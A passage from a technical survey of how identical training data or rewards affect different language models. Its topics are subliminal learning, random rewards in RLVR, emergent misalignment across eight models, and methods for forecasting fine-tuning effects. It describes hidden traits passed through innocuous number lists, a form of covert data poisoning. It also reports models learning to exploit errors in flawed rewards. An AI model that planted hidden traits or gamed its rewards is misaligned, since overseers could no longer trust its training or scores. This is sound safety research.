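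Matching models on more measures doesn't always help. When Lu and colleagues tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, the ranking of the branches depended on how they scored the answers. A match on sycophancy would therefore be weak evidence that two models are alike.

Acikgoz and colleagues also found that entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens, did not reliably predict accuracy after RLVR. The SFT and distilled checkpoints had overlapping entropies before RLVR, and some SFT checkpoints with higher entropy finished with lower accuracy, even though higher entropy could help RLVR by producing more varied answers to learn from. A more useful measure was the share of the student's tokens to which the teacher gave a higher probability than the student did. Choosing the teacher with the highest share picked the best one for two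 of three students. This measure depends on both models, so no test of the student alone could replace it.

In principle, even a complete set of output tests might not be enough to predict how a model will respond to further training. The two-weight model gives the same output at (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) but responds differently to the same training step. Internal measurements could distinguish those two starting points, and a full enough set of them would amount to comparing the weights. The objection is therefore right that a difference must exist before the shared training begins. But developers choose between checkpoints using a limited set of tests, and in these experiments the usual tests did not detect the difference. A short trial of the planned training would measure the response directly.

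## The same training data given to different models

Researchers also give the same training data to finished models from different developers. These comparisons matter in practice because developers often copy methods that worked on somebody else's model. The results are harder to interpret than comparisons between branches of one pretraining run, because the models differ in pretraining data, architecture, vocabulary and later training. Researchers studying subliminal learning, reinforcement learning and emergent misalignment have found large differences between models and then tried to isolate the cause.

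### A preference learned from lists of numbers

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from a teacher model to a student through data that does not mention the trait. In the best-known experiment, Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a system prompt (a standing instruction) to love owls. This teacher wrote lists of numbers, and the researchers removed anything that referred to the trait. They fine-tuned a copy of the same model, without the prompt, on the remaining lists. The student came to prefer owls too, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*.

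Transfer succeeded mainly when the teacher and student started from the same weights. A student from another family also differs from the teacher in its training text, its tokenizer, and how its developer fine-tuned it. Any of these differences could explain why transfer failed across families, but Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that gives a reason to suspect the starting weights.

### Why a shared start helps

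Suppose the teacher and student both start at the weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small gradient step on its own loss $L_T$, for example to learn a preference, which moves it by $\delta = -\varepsilon \nabla L_T(\theta_0)$. The student then trains to match the teacher's outputs on some inputs, which may have nothing to do with that preference.

Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on those inputs with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by $J\delta$. If the student minimizes half the squared difference, one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ moves it by $\eta J^{\top} J \delta$. The effect on the teacher's loss is

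$$\nabla L_T \cdot (\eta J^{\top} J \delta) = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\, \delta^{\top} J^{\top} J \delta = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\, \|J\delta\|^2$$

This can't be positive, so to first order the student never gets worse on the teacher's own objective. It improves unless $J\delta$ is zero, in which case the chosen inputs reveal nothing about how the teacher changed. The argument also holds for the cross-entropy loss that language models use, which puts another matrix between $J^{\top}$ and $J$ without changing the sign.

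To see what goes wrong with a different start, we can add a second output, $h = w_1 w_3$, to the two-weight model. The main output is still $f = w_1 w_2$. A teacher with weights (1, 1, 1) takes one step towards a target of 2 for $f$, with learning rate 0.1. Its weights become (1.1, 1.1, 1), which also raises $h$ from 1 to 1.1. Two students then each take one step at the same learning rate to match only $h$.

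| Student's starting weights | $f$ before | $h$ before | $f$ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.01 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0.79 |

The first student's value of $f$ moves slightly towards the teacher's target, although the student never trained on $f$. The second student starts with the same value of $f$, but raising $h$ requires lowering the shared weight $w_1$, which moves $f$ away from the target.

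Cloud and colleagues used the same structure in an experiment with handwritten digits, which Li and colleagues analyse using the tangent kernel. The teacher learned to classify digits, and the student learned only to reproduce the teacher's extra "ghost" outputs on random noise. The digit outputs and the ghost outputs depended on the same earlier layers, so the student could learn about digits without training on any.

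The theorem covers a single step by each model. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it guarantees nothing about later steps once the teacher has moved far from the shared start. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, examined later steps in the digit experiment and found that the gradient for matching the ghost outputs stayed weakly aligned with the gradient for classifying digits throughout training. This alignment contributed to what the student learned. The owl experiment is further from the theorem's assumptions, because its teacher was changed by a prompt rather than a gradient step, and its student was trained on sampled numbers instead of the teacher's full outputs.

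### Transfer without a shared start

The theorem shows that, given its other assumptions, a shared starting point is sufficient for some transfer, but not that it is necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026), a study from the research group EleutherAI, tested whether it is necessary by varying one shared property at a time.

The researchers fine-tuned teacher models to prefer a particular animal, had them generate lists of numbers, and trained student models on those lists. Control students trained on lists generated by the same base model without the preference. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median gain in percentage points among those students.

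| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initialization, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different initialization, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
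| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every row. For Pythia pairs with nothing shared, chance alone would rarely have put more than about 2% of runs above every control. A shared start makes transfer far stronger. The medians understate the gap, because 35.3 is the median for nearly all the same-model runs, while 0.8 is the median for only the most successful fifth of the others. Transfer between different models was occasionally large, with a maximum gain of 61 points.

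"Initialization" in the table means the random weights before pretraining, whereas the theorem requires the teacher and student to begin fine-tuning from the same weights. Two Pythia models with the same random weights but different data orders have different weights by the time fine-tuning begins, so only the same-model rows meet the theorem's condition. Sharing the random weights still helped in Pythia, but not in OLMo.

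Tang and colleagues trained new Pythia models because the published ones labelled as having different initial weights did not actually have them. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long student training that damaged the student's general ability to predict text. This was much less of a problem for OLMo, so the damage can't account for all the transfer.

A second set of experiments used on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text that the student writes. Sharing a base model with the teacher gave students no consistent advantage. A bear preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in 13 of the 30, the teacher from another model transmitted more of it than a teacher made from the student's own base model. These students could learn about the animal directly, because the teacher's probabilities cover animal names even when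 the text contains none. Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss in a version that used only the teacher's ten or so most likely tokens. Some transfer remained within one model, but almost none from the smaller Pythia to the larger one. Transfer between different models may therefore depend more on openly visible information, such as the probabilities of animal names, although this comparison covers few pairs.

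### Good teachers and good students

Tang and colleagues also gave the same teacher's numbers to different checkpoints of one Pythia run. Later checkpoints generally acquired more of the preference from a given late teacher. Later checkpoints were also better teachers, but the two abilities did not develop together. The checkpoint at step 85,000 transmitted a stronger preference to later students than it acquired itself.

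The product of a number for the teacher and a number for the student, corrected for how close the two checkpoints were in training, explained 90% to 97% of the variation in transfer between pairs left out of the fit. In an extreme case from the experiments with on-policy distillation, teachers made from the checkpoint at step 2,000 passed the preference to late students, whereas late teachers passed almost none of it to a student at step 2,000. A failed transfer between two different models could likewise be due to a poor teacher or an unresponsive student rather than a mismatch between their weights.

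### Competing explanations of the signal

Blank and colleagues explain subliminal learning through steering vectors, directions that push a model towards a trait when added to its activations. They measured this vector as the average shift that a trait prompt caused in the teacher's activations. Removing the vector while the teacher wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all the transfer, and adding it without the prompt was enough to produce transfer. Fine-tuning shifted the student's activations in a similar direction, and reversing that shift removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

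On this account, transfer fails between model families because each model uses different directions for the same concept. When Blank and colleagues added OLMo's own vector for a trait to OLMo, the model became worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher with that trait. Training makes the data more likely, so it should not push a student toward a vector that makes the data less likely.

Some of Blank and colleagues' stronger claims conflict with the Pythia results. They found subliminal learning only with LoRA and with optimizers such as Adam, but Tang and colleagues found it when they trained all the weights with plain SGD at a much higher learning rate. Once Tang and colleagues accounted for the strength of the teacher's preference, they could also no longer detect a link between how well a teacher's vector steers a model and how well the trait transfers.

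*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) suggests that the signal travels through accidental connections between weights. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. If the teacher's numbers reflected meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives, the noise should have weakened the transfer. But the noise changed both the numbers and the student, so it may also have made the student easier to change in general.

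Hadley and Gultepe found that students imitate a steering vector if the teacher was steered with one, but not if the teacher was prompted. Their results may disagree with those of Blank and colleagues partly because the two groups used different measurements. Blank and colleagues compared the student with the shift caused by the prompt, while Hadley and Gultepe compared it with a vector computed from questions about the animal. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried and failed to train a steering vector directly on numbers from prompted teachers, so the difference in measurement doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

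### Random rewards in reinforcement learning

In RLVR, each model trains on its own answers, so different models can share only the problems and the rule for rewarding answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several models on one set of mathematics problems with increasingly poor rewards. The table shows how much Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from its starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

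| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in a box | 13.8 |

In one model, rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards, and the Llama models gained little or got worse with random ones.

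Shao and colleagues link the difference to what they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math often writes a Python program while solving a problem and predicts the program's output, although it can't run code. The next table covers the models that wrote code before RLVR. The Llama models and OLMo2-7B wrote none.

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
|---|---|---|---|
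| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

With random rewards, the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that contained code rose to as much as 95.6%. This could have been a side effect, since a model might use code mainly on problems that it finds easy. To test whether using code itself changes accuracy, the researchers forced each model to begin its answers with a statement that it would use Python. Accuracy rose by 15.0 points in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but fell by 19.4 in Qwen2.5-7B and 21.6 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The effect of the same opening therefore depends on what a model has already learned to do with code.

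The reward for boxed answers stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B when researchers withheld it from answers that contained code. In OLMo2-7B-SFT, which does worse with code, the original reward lowered the score, but the restricted version raised it by 8.9 points.

### How a coin toss can train a model

Shao and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that takes several answers to the same problem and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. It then makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. If the rewards are random, these changes should cancel on average.

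Reinforcement and discouragement may not cancel out, because GRPO limits each update through a rule called clipping. Suppose it stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20%, and stops discouraging it once its probability has fallen by 20%. A token that starts at 0.1 can reach either limit, at 0.12 or 0.08. Above the upper limit GRPO can only discourage the token, and below the lower limit it can only reinforce it. A token that starts at 0.9 can reach the lower limit, at 0.72, but not the upper one, at 1.08, because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping can therefore push a very likely token up but never down, so it favours whatever the model already tends to do, which in Qwen2.5-Math includes writing code.

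When the researchers turned off clipping, random rewards no longer reliably increased code use or accuracy in 650 steps of training. Accuracy varied widely between these runs, and some improved by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how concentrated a model's probabilities are. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of imperfect rewards, reports that other researchers consider the clipping bias too small to provide a signal. Those researchers attribute the gains to the strength of the model, since they have also found gains outside the Qwen family.

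### Had Qwen already seen the test?

Another possible difference is that Qwen2.5-Math was pretrained on the test problems and Llama was not. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards could then work by making a model more likely to recall stored answers, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes.

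*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with the same settings and found the same pattern on MATH-500. Random rewards clearly helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or harmed it. They also had little effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, so the response to random rewards isn't a fixed property of the Qwen family.

Results on tests written after the models' pretraining support the contamination objection. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for correct rewards, while other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Checking the Checkers* likewise reports that only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated test. But these tests may also be harder, and a habit such as writing code may not help equally with every kind of problem.

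An artificially low starting score is another source of error, because it inflates the gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that several papers on reinforcement learning, including the one discussed here, compare trained models with original models that were poorly prompted. Shao and colleagues found that even meaningless placeholder text in the prompt could greatly improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial score. If training mostly teaches a model to answer in a suitable format, a model that starts with the wrong format will appear to learn more mathematics than one that starts with the right format.

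Later experiments weaken the idea that Qwen is unique. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that flawed rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of reasoning task, even though the model almost never wrote code before or after training. Code reasoning is therefore only one way such rewards can work.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applies RLVR to successive checkpoints of OLMo 2, rather than to different model families, using synthetic school mathematics problems. Early checkpoints barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards, and some runs from midtraining checkpoints also reached high accuracy with random rewards. Architecture and vocabulary can't explain these differences because the checkpoints share both. But midtraining adds mathematics data, so the experiment can't show whether the later checkpoints improved more because they reason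 better or because they are more familiar with such problems.

### Giving Llama the habits of Qwen

The best evidence about cause comes from changing one model before reinforcement learning. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) first trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with identical settings on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

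Before reinforcement learning, Qwen checked its work, abandoned failing attempts, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. To test whether these behaviors mattered, Gandhi and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama on worked examples that contained them, then repeated the reinforcement learning, after which Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's performance.

Examples with the same habits but wrong final answers worked equally well, so Llama did not need to see correct solutions. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless tokens left Llama at around 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone were not enough. These controls are strong evidence that the habits caused much of the difference, because the architecture and original pretraining stayed the same.

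The examples came from Countdown itself, so they could have taught Llama something about the game besides these habits. Gandhi and colleagues also continued Llama's pretraining on general mathematical text chosen to contain more of the habits, and Llama again matched Qwen's improvement. They suggest that reinforcement learning can amplify only behaviour that already appears in some successful answers.

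Some differences between the two families remain after priming. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to exploit errors in a flawed reward even when primed, while Qwen models of similar size did.

### Emergent misalignment in eight models

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad advice. Researchers have found it in many models, but usually with different data and tests. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets with the same LoRA settings. They then tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out questions on the same subject as the training data.

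If a model shows a behaviour at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ after it, they measure the shift as

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

This measure is the increase in bad behaviour caused by fine-tuning, divided by the largest increase possible. The table gives its average over all behaviours and datasets, along with the change in scores on three tests of general ability.

| Model | Average shift | Change in ability (points) |
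|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Fine-tuning on harmless answers to the same prompts caused almost no shift, so the harmful content was responsible. Model size doesn't explain the ranking, since the two Gemma 3 models had almost identical shifts and the largest model ranked second.

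The recipe could also change some models more than others. Qwen3.8-27B uses ordinary attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, and the LoRA settings left the equivalent parts of the other 48 unchanged. Domingues and colleagues suggest that this may explain its near-zero result, so the result is weak evidence that the model is naturally resistant. All eight models used the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others. Ministral's lost ability could account for part of its high score, because a model that knows less gives more false answers.

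Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so small differences in rank may not hold if training is repeated. The choice of scale also matters. Gemma-4-31B's deception shift of 0.425 would mean a rise of 17 percentage points from a starting rate of 60%, but 38 points from a starting rate of 10%. The reported starting rates for deception were already between 46% and 70%.

A single average can also hide differences between models. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight general questions that most earlier studies used. In 68% of these pairs, the shift in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Two models can therefore seem equally affected by harmful data while one becomes more deceptive and the other more discriminatory.

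### Changing only the pretraining mixture

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of pretraining data on emergent misalignment, because the eight models differ in many other ways. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on artificial sequences so they could vary the data mixture directly. Every task had two valid kinds of answer, which they called "aligned" and "misaligned", although neither was harmful in itself.

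They varied the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%, then fine-tuned every model to always give aligned answers. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on misaligned answers to one task in one domain (a particular source of inputs) and measured how much the misaligned answers spread to the same task in other domains.

| Task | Spread at the lowest share | Spread at the highest share |
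|---|---|---|
| Hardest | about 7% | about 15% |
| Easiest | within 15% to 18% | within 15% to 18% |

For the hardest task, more misaligned pretraining roughly doubled the spread of misalignment beyond the domain used for fine-tuning. The spread also rose as a share of the misalignment within that domain, from 20% to 37%, so the increase was not only because the model learned the misaligned answers better. For the easiest task, the pretraining mixture hardly mattered.

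In a related experiment, misalignment spread more widely in tasks that the model had learned well. Askin and colleagues suggest that the model uses the same internal computation for a well-learned task in every domain, so changing that computation in one domain changes it in the others. More pretraining on misaligned answers to a hard task may help the model build this shared computation.

The experiment gives good evidence that pretraining data can change how far the effects of later training spread, even after a stage that teaches every model to give aligned answers. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because its models chose between two arbitrary kinds of answer, which involves no knowledge of harm. Harmful pretraining text could also teach a large model to recognize and refuse harm, as the safety text did in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

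### How judges and thresholds change the comparison

Most studies of emergent misalignment use another language model to score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. They usually count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Suppose fine-tuning lowers a typical answer's alignment score from 35 to 25 in one model and from 45 to 35 in another. Both scores drop by 10 points, but only the first model's answer now counts as misaligned.

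Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that much of this research relies on weak measurements. Domingues and colleagues cite Gupta and colleagues' finding that the misalignment rate can change substantially when the same answers are rescored with a different judge or threshold. Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on harmless data about aesthetic preferences. By the usual rule, 54 of its 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned. Kaczér and colleagues had reported a rate of 4.0% after training on insecure code. A low rate may therefore reflect a general weakening of the model's safeguards or abilities, and a comparison between models needs a control for each model, fine-tuned on harmless data.

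The choice of threshold can change the measured size of an effect without changing its direction. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) measured how much a further stage of training reduced emergent misalignment, then recalculated the result at several thresholds. The average reduction was 1.6 points with a threshold of 20 and 6.7 with a threshold of 40. At every threshold, at least 96% of runs showed a reduction. In this case, changing the threshold would not overturn a claim that training reduces misalignment, but it might overturn a claim that training has four times the effect on one model as on another.

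## Predicting what a fine-tuning run will do

The same data can affect two models differently, so developers would like to predict what fine-tuning will do to a particular model. Some researchers have tried to do this from the starting model's probabilities, activations and gradients. Others run a short, restricted fine-tuning run as a test.

A forecast is useful only if it is more accurate than a simple guess. The simplest guess is that nothing will change or, when predicting how scores will differ between test questions, that every question will get the average score.

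### How surprising a new fact is

Training a model on one odd text can make it repeat the text's key word in the wrong places. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) call this priming in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. One of their texts claims that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. A model trained on it also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

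They looked for a measurement of a text, taken before training, that would predict how much priming it causes. Their dataset has 1,320 texts, ranging from plain facts to randomly shuffled words, and each contains one of 12 key words. They trained on each text in a separate run, putting it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of otherwise ordinary data. The priming score is the average, over a set of related prompts, of

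$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{key word} \mid \text{prompt})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{key word} \mid \text{prompt})}$$

The best predictor of priming was the probability that the model assigned to the key word, at its place in the text, before training. This probability correlated with priming more consistently than seven other measurements, including the text's length and the model's loss on the whole text. Key words with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 caused priming, and those above it caused very little. The pattern appeared in the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama model families.

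The correlation also held among the 110 texts that share a key word. This matters because a rare word starts with a low probability everywhere, so even a small rise gives a large ratio, which could produce the pattern by itself. Texts that share a key word have the same related prompts and the same probabilities before training, so starting probability can't explain the differences between them.

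Sun and colleagues also tested whether the low probability causes the priming. They rewrote the 48 texts with the strongest priming so that each led up to its key word. One rewritten text describes a ripe banana as bright red-orange before calling it vermilion. This made the key word less surprising and reduced priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, although the models still learned the original text. Other kinds of rewriting reduced priming less.

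Surprising words may cause more priming because the model has to change more to learn them. Raising a word's probability from 0.00001 to 0.9 adds 13.7 to its log-odds, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 4.4. If this were the whole explanation, priming would grow as the model memorized the text. Over the first five training steps, the two rose together in PaLM 2, but not in Gemma or Llama. In PaLM 2, undoing the largest 8% of the weight changes also removed most of the priming but left memorization largely intact. The researchers say they do not yet know the mechanism.

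Key-word probability depends on both the text and the model, so it might predict how the same text will affect different models. These experiments don't test that directly, because they compare different texts within one model. A direct test would be to fine-tune two models on texts whose key words are improbable under only one of them, and check whether the texts cause more priming in that model.

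### Persona vectors

Fine-tuning can also change a model's general character. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy. As Lambert explains, the method starts from a plain description of the trait. It collects activations with and without the trait and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}$$

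The method predicts a training example's effect by measuring how far the activations for its answer differ along $v$ from those for the base model's own answer. A large difference means the example is likely to shift the model towards the trait. The method can catch examples that a language-model content filter would miss. The result depends on the starting model, because a flattering answer differs less from the model's own answer if the model already flatters people.

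*Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that these vectors predict and control the personality shifts caused by narrow fine-tuning. It says the shifts may occur because training can lower the loss faster by adjusting an existing persona direction than by learning a narrow behaviour. Control and prediction need separate evidence. Adding a vector and seeing the trait appear shows that the direction affects behaviour, but testing prediction requires assigning a number before training and checking that it matches the size of the later shift. The method covers only traits that someone has thought to describe.

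### Adding the average of the training data

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, propose a way to forecast behavior that doesn't require naming a trait. They run the training examples through the model before fine-tuning and average the activations at each example's last token. They then add this average, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$, to the same model's activations while it answers test questions. Its answers are the forecast of how the model will behave after fine-tuning.

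One test used data that looked harmless but came from models with a hidden preference, as in subliminal learning. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the preferred item when asked for its favourite animal, place or leader.

| Preference in the data | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
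| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |

The forecast gets the direction right in three of the four cases, but its average error is 40.5 percentage points, only slightly better than the error of about 46 points from predicting no change. Wang and colleagues compare their method with keyword searches and a judgement by GPT-4o, both of which gave 0% in every case. Those are weak baselines, since the model names New York 76% of the time before training.

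The New York case failed because fine-tuning had an effect unrelated to the hidden preference. Fine-tuning on ordinary data without that preference lowered the rate to 0.8%. An average of the training data can't easily account for an effect that occurs with or without the preference.

A second test measured how often Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers after training on ordinary instructions or computer code. The rate started at 40.75% and rose to between 41.85% and 47.85% on four datasets. The forecasts were off by an average of 4.0 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for predicting no change.

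Even these error figures are probably too low, because the researchers tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. In one version of the Reagan test, the forecast was 18.8% with $\alpha = 1$, 21.4% with $\alpha = 2$ and 3.2% with $\alpha = 3$. Large values make the model write nonsense. A developer who didn't yet know the outcome would need a rule for choosing $\alpha$. The method is faster than fine-tuning and testing, taking about 450 seconds for the panda data compared with about 2,500, but at this accuracy it gives a rough warning at best.

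### Which questions will get harmful answers

A model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data may answer one question dangerously and another normally. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to predict these differences from how the model represented each question before that fine-tuning. They used LoRA to fine-tune two Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice or insecure code.

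For each question, they measured the activations along 150 random directions and squared the results. They then fitted a Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, to predict on a scale from 0 to 100 how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be. They tested it on held-out questions from sets of 320 or 1,414.

The Lasso explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in scores. In the best case, its root-mean-square error was 16.4 points, compared with 24.1 for always predicting the average score. In the worst case, it was 20.8, compared with 24.0. Activations from the pretrained model worked about as well as those from the instruction-tuned model that the researchers fine-tuned.

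This is better than the simple guess, but it doesn't forecast a new training run. The researchers fitted the Lasso to scores from the finished model, so a developer would have to complete the fine-tuning and score some answers before predicting the rest. A true forecast would require fitting the Lasso on one run and testing it on another. The activations may also mostly reflect each question's topic, so a harder baseline would predict scores from the topic alone.

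Zhang and colleagues also used the training data and the starting model together to predict how each test question's activations would change. The more a question's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more closely they later shifted in the same directions as the training prompts' activations. With activations from the last token of each prompt, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in a middle layer but only 26% in the final one. Overlap with random directions explained less than 5%. The overlap with training prompts doesn't predict whether the answers will become harmful.

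How well the model had learned the harmful data was also a good predictor of how harmful its answers would be. The researchers repeated the training on financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, and runs with a lower training loss generally gave more harmful answers. On 320 questions, no run scored more than about 2 points higher for harmlessness than a run with a higher loss. But the final training loss isn't known in advance, so a forecast based only on the data and the starting model leaves out an important predictor.

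### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Suppose training has reached a minimum, where the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. Increasing the weight of example $i$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ adds $\epsilon g_i$ to the total, where $g_i$ is that example's gradient. The network's weights then have to move by some $d$ that cancels this addition. Since moving by $d$ changes the gradient by about $Hd$, we need $Hd = -\epsilon g_i$. The resulting change in any measure of behaviour $f$ is

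$$\nabla f \cdot d = -\epsilon\, \nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

For example, a model with a single parameter $w$ might fit the numbers 1, 2 and 6 by minimizing half the sum of squared errors. The best $w$ is their average, 3. The Hessian is 3, and the gradient for the number 6 is $3 - 6 = -3$, so $w$ should rise by 1 for each unit of extra weight on that number. Removing the number takes away one unit of weight, so the predicted $w$ is 2. The true average of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the predicted change has the right direction but is too small. For a 10% cut in the number's weight, the prediction is 2.9 and the true value is 2.897.

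The derivation requires a single stable minimum and an invertible Hessian. Neural networks usually have neither, because their weights can often change in some directions without affecting the loss. Researchers therefore add a damping term to make the Hessian invertible. At a checkpoint partway through training, the gradients also don't sum to zero, as they would at a minimum.

An example's influence can also change sign as the weights change, just as raising one output of the three-weight model could raise or lower the other, depending on the starting weights.

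In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in networks during training. They used a Bayesian version of the influence function that doesn't need the inverse. It samples many sets of weights near a checkpoint and records each set's loss on two examples. If weights that do well on one example also tend to do well on the other, training on the first should help with the second.

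They expected influence to change most when a network moves from one kind of solution to another. Suppose the sampled weights follow the new solution with probability $\pi$ and the old one otherwise. The covariance between the losses on examples $i$ and $j$ then includes the extra term

$$\pi(1 - \pi)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j$$

where $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ are the differences in average loss between the two solutions. If the new solution suits both examples, the term is positive and each example appears to help the other. If it suits only one, the term is negative. It is largest halfway through the change, when $\pi$ is one half.

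In one experiment, a small linear network was trained to list the features of animals and plants. It first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then individual species. Early on, training on "dog" helped with "sparrow", since both are animals. Once the network was learning to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" made it worse at "sparrow". An early estimate of how "dog" training affects "sparrow" would therefore have the wrong sign later.

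Retraining the network without "dog" showed a similar pattern, so the sign change wasn't just a product of the Bayesian estimate. In another test, removing an example for only a short part of training did the most damage when that part coincided with the predicted peak of the example's influence.

The language model Pythia showed similar changes during pretraining. Very early on, training on opening brackets and similar marks helped the model learn the closing ones, and vice versa, but this effect soon reversed. Tokens that continue an earlier pattern in the text began to influence one another more after about 128 steps, and this influence peaked at around 30,000 steps and then fell. In a small language model, giving these patterns more weight sped up the development of the relevant circuit more when it was done as the circuit began to form than when it was done earlier.

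Some other methods add up an example's estimated influence over many checkpoints. This suits training whose result depends on its path, but an example that helps at one stage and harms at another can have a total near zero even though it mattered at both. Lee and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their Bayesian theory and ordinary gradient descent. Their experiments also cover training from scratch. A short fine-tuning run may not go through such large changes, so an estimate from its starting checkpoint could stay accurate for longer.

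### Fine-tuning as a test

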